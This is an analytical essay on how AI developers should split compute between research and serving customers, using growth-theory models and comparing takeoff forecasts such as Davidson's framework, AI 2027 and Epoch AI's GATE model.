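The three plans that average 50% research end with equally good models but differ in how long the developer can sell them. Research in the last year earns little because little time is left to use the results. In this example, no fixed research share does better than using all compute to serve users throughout.

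### Why the best plan is all or nothing

Because growth compounds, the developer gets the largest K at T by maximising the sum of (1 − u) × v over the four years. The shadow value of v, written q, is how much one more unit of v would add to that sum if the developer used it in the best way from then on.

Over a short time dt, a developer that puts all its chips into serving adds v × dt to the sum. If it puts them all into research, it adds θ × v × dt to v, which is worth q × θ × v × dt. Research is therefore better when θ × q is above 1, and serving is better when it is below 1. Splitting chips between the two never beats putting them all into the better one, because every chip moved has the same effect.

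At T, q is zero, since the developer has no time left to sell anything. During a final period of serving, each unit of v adds one unit to the sum every year, so q equals the time left, T − t. The developer should switch when

θ × (T − t) = 1

or 1/θ years before the end. Further back, q is higher still, because a higher v also makes each year of research add more. The best plan is therefore all research until 1/θ years before T, and all serving after that. If T is less than 1/θ years away at the start, the developer should only serve.

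With θ at 0.5, the developer switches to serving users after two years. By then v has grown to 0.5 × e^(0.5 × 2), or about 1.36, and the next two years of serving multiply compute by e^(1.36 × 2), or about 15.

Economists solved problems like this in the 1960s. Srinivasan (1964), in *Optimal Savings in a Two-Sector Model of Growth*, objected to the usual assumption that people save a constant proportion of income, and derived the saving decision instead. Stoleru (1965), in *An optimal policy for economic growth*, also looked for the best policy. Shell (1968), in *Applications of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle to Economics*, gives a very similar rule for a planner who divides output between consumption and investment. The planner invests all output while a unit of capital is worth more than a unit of consumption, and consumes it all while capital is worth less. A mixture can be best only when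 the two are worth the same.

The developer's equations assume that research progress depends on the share of chips research gets, so a fleet ten times as large makes no faster progress at the same share. This strongly favours doing research first. If progress is instead proportional to the number of research chips, serving early also speeds up later research. A developer that serves for 1.4 years, researches for 1.6 and serves for the last year then grows its compute about 25-fold, compared with 15-fold if it starts with research. If progress rises only with the square root of the number of research chips, starting with a period of serving no longer helps. How quickly research returns diminish can therefore determine whether a developer should serve or research first, as well as how much research it should do.

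### Diminishing returns to research

No large developer is known to alternate between all research and all serving. One reason is that developers run the most promising experiments first, so the last research chip adds less than the first. To model this, let research raise v at a rate of θ × u^λ, where λ is below 1. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes λ = 1/2, so halving a developer's research share cuts its pace of progress by only 29%.

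With λ at one half, moving a little more compute to research gains q × θ × v ÷ (2 × √u) per unit moved and loses v in serving. The two are equal when

u = (θ × q ÷ 2)²

The research share now follows q down as the end approaches. To find the path, consider what a unit of v contributes each year. It adds 1 − u through serving. Through research it adds θ × √u more units of v, which are worth 2u at the best share. The total is 1 + u, so q falls at that rate and reaches zero at T. The solution is

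u = tan²(θ × (T − t) ÷ 2)

with the angle in radians. With θ at 0.5, research takes every chip until about 3.1 years before the end, then shrinks smoothly to nothing. Compute grows about 22-fold. The best fixed share, about 21%, gives 13-fold growth, so a developer with diminishing returns loses less by keeping its split constant.

### Falling prices

A developer may have to cut its price to sell more answers, because the customers who value them most buy first. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models a company with monopoly power that chooses how many tokens to sell, given what consumers will pay, and how much data and compute to use for training.

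Suppose revenue from serving rises only with the square root of the serving share, while research again has constant returns. The developer should never stop serving, because the first few chips used for serving earn so much. It should keep its best customers while it does research and add the others later. The table shows the best research share in the middle of each year.

| Year | Constant returns | Diminishing returns to research | Falling prices |
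|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | 100% | 52% | 87% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 56% |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

A small developer with many competitors has less reason to hold back, since its own sales hardly affect the market price. Falling prices matter more for a developer with few close substitutes, or one whose fleet is growing faster than demand.

### Paying the bills

The simple plan also has a practical problem, because the developer has to pay for its chips for two years with no revenue.

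Suppose each year's bills use up money that could have bought 20% more compute. Full-time serving would then finance 30% growth at the start instead of 50%, and compute would grow at a rate of (1 − u) × v − 0.2. A developer without investors or savings can't let this rate fall below zero unless it gives up chips, so its research share, u, can't exceed 1 − 0.2 ÷ v. This is the earlier rule that research must stay below the gross margin.

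Research raises v, so the developer can cover its bills with fewer chips, and the limit on research rises from 60% to 71% after one year and 80% after two. The best plan is to research up to the limit for two years and then only serve for two. Compute grows 5.1-fold under this plan, compared with 3.3-fold for a developer that only serves.

If investors cover the bills for the first two years, the developer can put all its chips into research during that time, and its compute grows about tenfold. The investors pay 40% of the price of the original fleet, which roughly doubles the size of the final fleet before any repayment. Outside finance helps most at the start, when the developer would otherwise need the largest share of its chips to earn enough to cover its bills.

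*Optimal Growth in a Two-Sector Model of Capital Accumulation* (Uzawa, 1963) found a similar pattern for a poor country. The model assumes that workers need a minimum amount of consumer goods, and that capital can move freely between making consumer goods and making more capital, much as most AI chips can switch between uses. A country with little capital should make only the minimum of consumer goods and put everything else into capital until it reaches a critical amount of capital per worker. It should then make more consumer goods, gradually approaching a steady mix.

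Uzawa also found that a country can be too poor for any plan to work. Below one level of capital per worker, its capital shrinks however it divides its resources. Below a second, lower level, it can't produce the minimum even if it makes only consumer goods. In the example, a developer whose v is below 0.2 is below the lower level. It can't pay its bills even with every chip serving users, so it needs investors before it can choose a split.

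SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel predicts in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that the largest developers will keep reducing the share of compute they use to serve users. He puts the basic cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt. If a megawatt costs $13 million a year and earns $35 million when it serves users, a developer needs to use 37% of its fleet for serving to cover its compute bill. If a megawatt earns $65 million, the developer needs 20%.

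Dwarkesh Patel asked what would have to be true for developers to cut serving just as each serving chip earns more. In the four-year problem, research raises v in proportion to its current level, so higher revenue per chip makes a chip-hour of serving and a chip-hour of research both more valuable, and doesn't by itself favour either. The split shifts towards research because the developer can pay its bills with fewer chips. But if a year of research adds a fixed amount to v, however high v already is, higher revenue per chip favours serving. Dylan Patel's prediction therefore depends on research gains growing along with the business.

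He also argues that the shift has begun, because Anthropic was adding more compute each month in 2026 while its monthly revenue gains had levelled off. A rising research share could explain this, but so could price cuts or weaker demand.

### Discounting, obsolescence and uncertainty

If compute at T is all that matters, a discount rate has no effect on the plan, because it reduces the value of every plan by the same factor. It matters when owners prefer growth now to the same growth later. The final serving period then lengthens:

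| Yearly rate | Final period of serving |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 years |
| 10% | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 3.1 years |
| 50% or more | The whole plan |

At 50%, the discount rate equals θ, so gains from research lose value as fast as they grow.

The table also applies to obsolescence, if v falls at the given rate each year because rivals release better or cheaper models. Research gains then shrink before the developer can sell them. If v falls 30% a year, the best four-year plan includes only about 11 months of research, and compute grows 3.3-fold, compared with 3.2-fold under full-time serving.

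Actual erosion can be much faster. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, costs fell about threefold in eight months. If a developer's revenue per chip fell that fast whenever it stopped improving its models, research would need a θ of about 1.6 just to keep v level. With a θ of 3, the final serving period would last about six months. The two-year period in the earlier example assumes a θ of 0.5, and nobody has measured the real value.

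Old chips, unlike old models, don't change the best time to switch, because chips wear out at the same rate whether they do research or serve users. But if a fifth of the fleet wears out each year, the developer ends with 6.8 times its original compute instead of 15 times. The fleet also shrinks by a third during the two research years, which a developer with customers to keep might be unable to accept.

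Uncertainty can shorten or lengthen the research period. A constant yearly chance that the plan ends early has the same effect as discounting at that rate, if the developer maximizes the average logarithm of its compute. If the plan ends after two years instead of four, a developer that did only research still has the fleet it started with, while one that served users has 2.7 times its starting fleet.

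Uncertainty about θ has the opposite effect in the same problem. If θ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, its average is still 0.5, but the best plan has about 2.4 years of research instead of 2.0. This is because compounding makes the gain from productive research larger than the loss from unproductive research. A developer could do even better by stopping research if its early results are poor.

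### Rivals

Steady erosion gives a developer a reason to do less research, but in practice competition seems to push developers to do more. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a model's profitability depends on how far its capability is ahead of its competitors', so even a market leader quickly loses economic value if it fails to keep pace. Companies must therefore invest continuously just to hold their position.

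Suppose customers buy only from the developer with the best models, and a rival starts level and improves by 20% a year. In the original four-year plan, two years of research build a lead that lasts until the end. If the rival improves by 30% a year, it overtakes eight months before the end, while the developer is trying to earn back its investment. The developer would then have to keep doing research while it serves customers. To match the rival year by year, it would need to devote at least 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, of its compute to research.

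The amount of research that competition justifies therefore depends on how sharply a developer's revenue falls when it loses its lead. Revenue should fall less sharply if models differ as much as Amodei expects. He also told Dwarkesh Patel that developers will compete by raising their research budgets. Each developer's research can take customers from the others, so the best share of compute for research may be higher for one developer acting alone than for all of them together.

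### How much depends on the end date

Nothing in the real world ends at T, and the plan changes a great deal when T does.

| Years until the end | Research before switching | Growth under the best plan | Serving throughout | Even split throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 4 | 2 years | 15-fold | 7.4-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 6 | 4 years | 1,600-fold | 20-fold | 33-fold |

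A developer that looks two years ahead should spend all of this year's compute on serving users, but the same developer should spend it all on research if it looks four years ahead. Of the two simpler plans, an even split beats full-time serving only when the end date is more than about five years away. The final period of serving lasts at most two years, whatever the end date.

The six-year result is unrealistic because compute would have to grow 40-fold a year during the last two years, far faster than chip factories could supply. In the four-year plan, compute grows about fourfold a year at the end, roughly as fast as Anthropic's compute spending has been growing. The assumption of constant returns to research is at best an approximation for a few years.

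The developer also ends by putting all its compute into serving because the model assumes that better models are worth nothing after T. Shell points out that a planner usually can't leave the final stock of capital unconstrained, because people still have to live after the plan ends, so Shell requires a minimum. A developer could instead give v a value at T. If each unit of v is worth one more year of growth, the serving period shrinks from two years to one. If each unit is worth two years, the serving period disappears, and the developer does research until T and never buys a chip.

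In Gan's model, the best source of extra compute for safety research during a takeoff depends on how much compute customers will receive afterwards. The developer starts the 18-month takeoff with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. A regulator wants to increase the safety share with the least loss to users. In Gan's main scenario, the extra compute should come only from customers if they will receive more than 63.5% of the developer's compute after the takeoff, because slowing capability research would delay the increase in their share. If they will receive less, it should come from both customers and capability research.

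Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months however the developer splits it, since developers sign contracts long before they use the chips. Serving fewer users therefore doesn't reduce the number of chips the developer has during the period. A developer also loses less time by postponing some research when its compute is growing. Halving the capability-research share from the start delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute didn't grow.

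Another way to avoid an arbitrary end date is to choose a target and reach it as soon as possible, as *Optimal Paths of Capital Accumulation Under the Minimum Time Objective* (Kurz, 1964) does for a two-sector economy. To increase its compute tenfold, the developer in the example should research for 1.7 years and then serve users for two, which takes 3.7 years instead of the 4.6 needed with full-time serving. But the best split now depends on the size of the target, as it did on the end date. The developer should do no research if the target is 2.7-fold growth or less, and only research if the target is a particular value of v.

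A long-run split that doesn't depend on T appears when research returns diminish as models improve. Suppose a year of full-time research adds a fixed amount θ to v, and v erodes at a rate δ:

v′ = θ × u − δ × v

If the developer keeps u constant for long enough, v settles at θ × u ÷ δ. Compute then grows at θ × u × (1 − u) ÷ δ, which is highest when u is 50%. At that split, half the chips maintain the models and the other half earn money from them.

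With θ at 0.5, δ at 0.25 and v starting at 0.5, the best ten-year plan for the developer is to use all its chips for research for 1.6 years, split them evenly between research and serving users for 5.6 years, and use them all to serve users for the last 2.8. In a 20-year plan, the even split lasts 15.6 years, and the other two periods stay the same length. Shell calls this kind of result a turnpike theorem, because the best route for a long journey follows the same road most of the way, wherever the journey ends.

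The 50% share depends on revenue per chip rising in proportion to research. If it rises with the square root of research, the best long-run share is one third. Amodei argued in the interview that logarithmic returns lead developers to spend a substantial fraction on research, neither 5% nor 95%. Suppose revenue per serving chip is proportional to the logarithm of research compute, measured in multiples of the minimum needed for a model that anyone will pay for. If the whole fleet is ten times that minimum, the best research share is about 41%. At 100 times it is 24%, and at 1,000 times it is 16%. Logarithmic returns are a good argument against spending 95% on research, but the best share under them falls as fleets grow. Competition from rivals is a stronger reason to keep the share high.

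### If compute can be rented freely

The analysis so far has assumed that every chip used for research is taken from users. A developer that can rent any amount of compute at a market price doesn't face this conflict, so it can decide how much to use for each purpose separately. It should rent chips for serving until the last one earns just enough to cover its rent, and chips for research until the last one adds value equal to its rent.

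For example, suppose the value of the last serving unit, in millions of dollars a year, is 60 − S when S units serve users, and the value of the last research unit is 50 − 0.5 × R when R units do research. If each unit rents for $30 million a year, the developer should use 30 units for serving and 40 for research. Then demand grows, and every serving unit becomes worth $10 million a year more.

| Situation | Serving | Research | Value of the last unit in each use |
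|---|---|---|---|
| Before demand grows | 30 | 40 | $30 million |
| After, with free renting at $30 million | 40 | 40 | $30 million |
| After, with a fixed fleet of 70 | 36.7 | 33.3 | $33.3 million |

When demand grows, research keeps all its chips if the developer can freely rent more, but loses nearly seven units if the fleet is fixed. Compute then becomes worth $33.3 million a unit inside the company. This is its shadow value, the most the developer should pay for one more unit. With either fleet, the best split makes the last unit equally valuable in serving users and in research.

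In the four-year problem, the developer delays serving users because it needs every chip for research. If it can freely rent more chips and borrow to pay for research, it has no reason to wait. From the first day, it should serve every customer who pays more than the rent on the chips needed to serve them. Research still affects serving, because better models raise what customers will pay, but serving more users no longer takes chips from research.

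Real developers are somewhere between these cases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could in principle get much more by outbidding other users. But Gan quotes Anthropic's filing as describing "a single, fungible pool" of compute, with demand that has historically exceeded capacity, so research and customers compete for that pool. If Anthropic keeps chips in research while paying customers wait, its managers presumably think the research is worth at least as much as the lost sales.

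The rental market also shows signs that developers can't get all the compute they want at the usual price. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, several times the usual cost of renting one. If Anthropic could rent as much as it wanted at that cost, it would keep adding compute until the last megawatt earned no more than its rent. Some gap between revenue and rent could remain even then, because $50 million is closer to an average than to what the last megawatt earns, and revenue also has to cover research and staff.

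Dylan Patel also attributes the low price to cloud companies selling most compute in advance, because they usually need a customer's commitment before they can borrow to build. SpaceX could charge $25 million to $40 million a megawatt because its chips were already running. He expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027. A developer that needs chips immediately therefore pays much more than one ordering for a later year, and should move more chips between research and serving in the meantime.

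Large developers also raise the price of compute when they rent more of it. Suppose one rents 50 megawatts at $13 million each, and renting five more pushes the price to $14 million for all 55. Its bill rises by $120 million, so the extra megawatts cost it $24 million each. Anthropic and OpenAI are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026, and Dylan Patel expects 40 to 50% in 2027. As they rent more of the supply, the market price becomes a worse estimate of what another chip costs them, and serving users and expanding capability again limit each other more.

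## How takeoff models set the split

A takeoff model forecasts how fast AI will go from automating part of human work to automating nearly all of it. Research shortens that time, so the forecast depends on how much compute goes to research. In the four-year problem, the developer looked for its own best split. Tom Davidson and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead set the shares in their models and calculated the results.

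### Davidson's framework

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counted a task as automatable if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year and had enough chips to replace everyone doing it. They might not actually hand it over until years later.

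Davidson measured the distance between the two points in effective compute. His best guess was that training an AI to do every task would take 10³⁶ operations with the methods of 2020, and training one to do 20% of them would take 10³², a 10,000th as much. He thought the gap could be anywhere from 10-fold to 100-million-fold. The time needed to cross it depends on how fast this product grows:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × compute per dollar × dollars spent on the run

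Spending on the training run equals the world's spending on compute times the fraction of compute that goes to the run. A larger run produces AI that can do more tasks. If there are enough chips to run this AI, it takes over those tasks in both the economy and research. The economy then produces more, so the same fraction of its output buys more chips. Faster research also makes chips cheaper and software more efficient. These changes allow a larger training run, and the cycle repeats.

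If AI takes over half of all tasks, output at least doubles, because people can concentrate on the other half. Output could rise as much as eightfold if AI did its half in unlimited quantities. Research has diminishing returns, but they differ greatly between chips and software. Each time cumulative spending on chip research doubles, compute per dollar doubles about five times. The same increase in software research brings about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

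In Davidson's model, investment speeds up when AI could automate 6% of tasks, which he calls the moment when investors and governments "wake up". He argued that even AI that couldn't automate every task could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while companies were investing only tens of billions in it.

### The shares he assumed

The table gives the shares from Davidson's summary and his full *Takeoff speeds report*, with both values where they differ. Its growth rates are yearly, converted from the continuously compounded rates Davidson uses.

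| Share | Starting value | Growth after "wake up" | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output spent on AI compute | About 0.02% (AI chip sales of $20 billion) | Spending rises 25% a year | 10% |
| World compute used for the largest training run | 0.001% to 0.01% in 2022 | Doubles or triples each year | 10% |
| World compute running AI for software research | Near zero | Very fast | 10% or 20% |
| World output spent on chip research | Just under 0.1% ($70 billion to $80 billion) | Spending rises 19% a year | 1% or 3% |

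Spending on people who do software research grows too, by 28% a year after "wake up" compared with 22% before.

Davidson derived his ceiling on compute spending from wages, which take about 60% of world output. If AI did the work, companies might pay a similar amount for chips, but he reduced the figure to 10% to allow for other costs. The full report also uses 30% in places. The ceiling for the largest training run corresponds to using 30% of the world's compute for four months. To estimate how fast spending could grow, he looked at how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War, how fast the chipmaker TSMC grew, and how long a chip factory takes to build. He described his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

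None of these is the share that goes to users. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out Davidson's equations, lists three uses of compute: producing goods and services, improving chips and improving software. Goods and services get what the other two don't use, which is at most about 70 to 80% once the shares reach their ceilings. The shares also apply to the whole world, so the model doesn't represent an individual developer that needs revenue from customers to buy chips. The nearest equivalent is the link between economic growth and spending on the largest run, which grows about four percentage points faster if world output grows 7% a year instead of 3%.

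### How the shares affect takeoff speed

The largest run's share of world compute matters most in Davidson's simplest calculation, where people do all the research. Effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year while that share is rising, and 2.5-fold a year once the share reaches its limit. Crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years if the share can rise tenfold. At the same growth rates, it would take ten years if the share couldn't rise at all, and under six if it could rise 100-fold.

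Davidson concluded, to his own surprise, that making training runs larger before AI is very capable leaves less room for a sudden increase later. He didn't recommend doing so, because larger runs could also make "wake up" happen sooner and leave less time to prepare.

The share used for AI researchers matters more as automation advances. In a simplified version of the model,

research input = L^(1 − f) × C^f

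where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute running AI researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. Doubling C raises research input by 15% when f is 20%, by 41% when f is 50%, and by 100% when AI does everything. Whether the ceiling is 10% or 20% therefore makes little difference at the start of takeoff but doubles the research input at the end.

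In Davidson's example for the end of takeoff, a developer trains an AI over four months with 10³² operations, and a tenth of the same compute could then run 100 million AI researchers. He estimated that doubling software efficiency would take four million researcher-years by then. That works out to about two weeks for 100 million researchers, though Davidson put it at about a month. With 1% of the compute, the same calculation gives nearly five months, and a shortage of compute for experiments could make it longer still.

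The complete model gives a wide range of results:

| Version | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, people do all the research | 8 years |
| Full model, people do all the research | 12 years |
| Full model, with automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |
| Davidson's own median | 3 years |

The simulations drew each uncertain value at random, and 80% of them produced a takeoff lasting between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's own median was about the same as the simulations' median, but he thought a very long takeoff was more likely than the simulations implied, because the model leaves out delays such as collecting data and putting AI to use. He gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last more than 20 years. When he assumed that training would take far less compute, the median of the simulations fell to 1.7 years.

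None of the seven values that Davidson found most important for takeoff speed is a compute share. The first two are the compute needed to train an AI that can do everything and the size of the gap. But the first affects takeoff speed partly through a share, the fraction of the world's chips used by the largest training run. If training takes relatively little compute, AI becomes capable while that fraction is still tiny, and developers can cross much of the gap just by raising it.

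### What has happened to those shares since

Davidson's starting values date from 2022 and 2023, and spending has since grown much faster than he expected. He wrote that he would be surprised if chip production grew by more than about 49% a year, even if the world tried its hardest. In 2026, the largest cloud companies were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching 1% of world output. The comparison is imperfect because his estimate covers all chips and, as he pointed out, makers of AI chips can grow faster than the whole industry by taking factory capacity from other products.

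The largest run's share also seems to have risen quickly at first. The middle of Denain and Wu's assumptions for GPT-4.5 is 70,000 H100s for about four months, equivalent to about 24,000 H100s for a year. That would be 0.3 to 0.4% of the world's AI compute in 2024, based on the totals in AI 2027. From that level, the share could rise only about 30-fold before reaching Davidson's ceiling. He had expected the share to get that close around 2030.

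Final runs at Anthropic have since used a smaller share of the world's AI compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of its 2026 models took, would occupy about 13,000 H100s for a year, which is less than 0.1% of the AI compute worldwide at the end of 2025. So a developer can keep improving its models without tripling that share every year. The largest run's share may still not have fallen, because Anthropic's largest models may have taken more compute and another company may have trained a larger model still.

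In Davidson's model, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Much of the progress since 2023 came from uses of compute that this measure captures poorly, such as experiments and longer reasoning. Davidson anticipated the effect of longer reasoning. He estimated that it could reduce the size of the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including this in the model moved its predicted date for full automation about five years earlier.

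### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a single leading developer, and its compute forecast divides that company's fleet by use:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
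| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring AI | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average fleet, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

In the scenario, AI takes over research during 2027. Once the company has plenty of AI researchers, it runs short of compute for their experiments, so the share for experiments rises from 6% to 35%. The share for running the AI researchers stays at 6%, because running more of them would leave less compute for experiments. The company also delays releasing its best models because they are more useful internally, and the serving share falls by half. Even so, serving compute grows from 75,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 2 million in late 2027.

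AI 2027 calls this division a best guess rather than an informed forecast. Its estimate of serving compute for 2024 starts from Altman's February figure of 100 billion words a day and assumes that output tripled by the middle of the year, then quadrupled when OpenAI released its reasoning models. The training estimate has less support. The forecast cites four months of pretraining on 100,000 H100s and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number. Together these would have used about 22% of the year's compute, so the 40% in the table must include a lot of other training.

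The rule for monitoring is that a model using a tenth as much compute checks half of all the text, which adds 5% to the compute used for serving users and running AI researchers. By that rule, monitoring would fall to about 1% of the fleet in late 2027, but the table shows it rising to 4%.

### How the forecast compares with 2025 and 2026

AI 2027 based its forecast mainly on OpenAI and predicted that company's size in 2025 very well, but not its split.

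| 2025 | AI 2027's forecast | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion | About $7 billion |
| Revenue | $14 billion | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Serving share | 30% | About 50% | About 40% |

The two forecasts of compute spending come from different parts of AI 2027. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily during 2025, it averaged between 0.9 and 1 million H100-equivalents, close to the forecast of 1 million. But serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute rather than the predicted 30%, which left research with about a third less than forecast.

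The leading company would make up for an error of that size in about four months, because the forecast has its compute growing 3.4-fold a year. If compute grew only 50% a year, making up the missing research compute would take nearly a year. Getting the split wrong therefore delays research much longer in a forecast where compute grows slowly.

The 2026 forecast of $30 billion or $40 billion in compute spending looks low, since OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion. The revenue forecast of $45 billion also looks low. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months, and another quarter like its third would bring its total for the year to $50 billion. The forecast that serving users would take 28% of compute fits Downing's estimate of less than a third for Anthropic, but that estimate may leave out free users, and the forecast was based on a different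 company.

Compute also seems to be concentrating in a few companies faster than AI 2027 expected. In its forecast, the combined share of the world's AI compute held by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rises from 11% at the end of 2024 to 43% at the end of 2027. If that share grew at a constant percentage rate, it would be about 17% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts their share in 2025 at 20 to 30%.

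The forecast's division of research compute is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In the forecast, training runs take 40% of all compute in 2024 and experiments take 4%, whereas Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its compute. Some of the difference arises because Denain and Wu count data generation and unreleased models as experiments. But even if data generation took 20% of OpenAI's compute, as in the forecast, nearly half would still have gone to experiments and unreleased models.

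This matters for the forecast of fast progress in 2027. In AI 2027, compute for experiments grows about 500-fold between 2024 and late 2027, because the fleet grows 60-fold and the share used for experiments grows nearly ninefold. A company that already uses a third of its compute for experiments can't raise that share ninefold. But it could still grow its fleet 60-fold, and it would start with more experiments. AI 2027 may therefore have underestimated research in 2024 more than it overestimated research in 2027.

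AI 2027 also gives AI researchers 4% of the whole fleet's compute in 2026, or about 6% of research compute. At Anthropic, the share of research compute was 12% in one week of July 2026. The forecast gives alignment research 3% of the compute for internal work other than training runs, while safety work used 6% of Anthropic's research compute that week. One week at one company is little evidence, particularly on safety, where Anthropic may devote more compute than other developers.

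### The group's later models

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the models behind its scenario. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. It puts that milestone about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

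Compute still helps determine the forecast date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the group first estimated how much effective compute automating coding would require. It based this estimate on how long a coding task AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. As in Davidson's model, progress then means accumulating effective compute until it reaches a threshold.

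Setting the threshold from past results makes the forecast less sensitive to the assumed split. Suppose forecasters think developers use 40% of their compute for training when the true figure is 20%. They will overestimate the compute behind past models by a factor of two, and so also the compute needed for the milestone. If the true share stays at 20%, they will overestimate future training compute by the same factor, so the errors cancel and the date doesn't change. The assumed split will make the date wrong only if the share changes in a way they didn't expect, for example if developers moved a lot of compute from serving users to research.

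The forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in the Q2.5 update.

### Input, trend or choice

In AI 2027's compute forecast, the split is an input. The forecasters chose a percentage for each use in each period, based on what they thought a company in that situation would do. In Davidson's model, the split is mostly a trend, since the shares grow at set rates from "wake up" until they reach their ceilings. Faster progress inside the model can bring "wake up" sooner and so change when that growth starts, but nothing that happens in the model can lead a developer to decide that a share has grown too large.

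If a price war halved what customers pay for AI, a real developer would have less money for chips and might have to cut research to pay its bills. In Davidson's model, spending on compute would still grow at the same rate. In AI 2027, the leading company would have less revenue, but its compute split would stay the same unless the forecasters changed the table.

AI 2027's figures for 2027 have the opposite problem. Revenue that year is $140 billion, and serving users takes an average of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, so each one earns about $78,000. Compute costs the company only $9,000 to $11,000 per H100-equivalent. A company that earned seven or eight times the cost of its serving chips would normally want many more of them, yet this one cuts its serving share from 20% to 13% during the year. The cut makes sense if few additional customers would pay as much, or if the company values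 research even more highly. AI 2027 gives the second reason, and a company that expects to automate its own research within months might well act that way. But AI 2027 assumes the decision without calculating whether it would be profitable.

Davidson acknowledges the same gap in his own model, which leaves out companies' incentives to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes at "wake up". The money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from investors impressed by demonstrations, but he modelled neither in detail. In reply to a reader, he called this a significant weakness. He said takeoff could be slower if AI companies capture little of the value they create, because they might be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion even after everyone has recognised AI's potential.

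Davidson's full report also partly defends the fixed growth rate. After "wake up", he expects the supply of chips to limit compute more than willingness to pay does. If factories are already expanding as fast as they can, higher profits mostly raise the price of chips, and a fixed growth rate may describe production well enough. In 2026, demand for chips exceeded supply and rental prices rose, which gives this some support. But spending also grew much faster than his rate, so supply limited it less than he expected.

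A shortage of chips makes it harder to choose between uses, because every chip used for research is then one that a paying customer wanted, as at Anthropic in spring 2026. But a shortage doesn't justify giving each use a fixed share.

Davidson's simulations cover some of this uncertainty by drawing different growth rates, with investment in one area tending to grow fast when investment in another does. But within each simulation, the rates stay as drawn, however profitable AI turns out to be. Epoch AI's GATE model addresses this problem by making investment, and the division of compute between training and running AI, choices inside the model.

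## The GATE model: the split as a planner's choice

*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, models a world economy in which one imaginary planner makes every investment decision, including how to divide compute between training and inference. The planner tries to maximize household consumption over many decades, not profit.

### From money to effective compute

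Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings. Spending on chips and on both kinds of research increases effective compute. Better software speeds up every chip already running, while better hardware improves only new chips. Chips lose 30% of their capacity each year.

Research has steeply diminishing returns in GATE. Software efficiency starts out growing 70% a year, and ten times as much research spending raises that rate by only 38%, because the rate is proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.14. Progress slows further as software approaches a ceiling, which is 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency by default, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

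Adding chips quickly is also expensive. If x is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of existing capacity, the planner pays this multiple of the ordinary price:

price multiple = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here a is the time the industry needs to expand (two years by default), and χ (set at 4) determines how steeply costs rise. Replacing the 30% of capacity lost each year costs 2.3 times the ordinary price. Doubling the pace of purchases from 100% to 200% of existing capacity raises the total cost nearly eightfold. The planner therefore has a reason to spread purchases over several years and improve software in the meantime.

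The default is probably too steep. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, the formula gives a price about 18 times the ordinary one, but chip prices did not rise nearly that much.

### Training opens up tasks and inference does them

Let C be the effective compute available in a year, D the part used for training and R the part used for inference:

C = D + R

All training adds to one continuous run of size M, so M grows at the rate

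M′ = D

Real developers train many separate models. *GATE* argues that the simplification is reasonable because training compute grows so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total.

A model can also do harder tasks if it uses more inference on each one. Its reach is

E = M × ι^(1/m)

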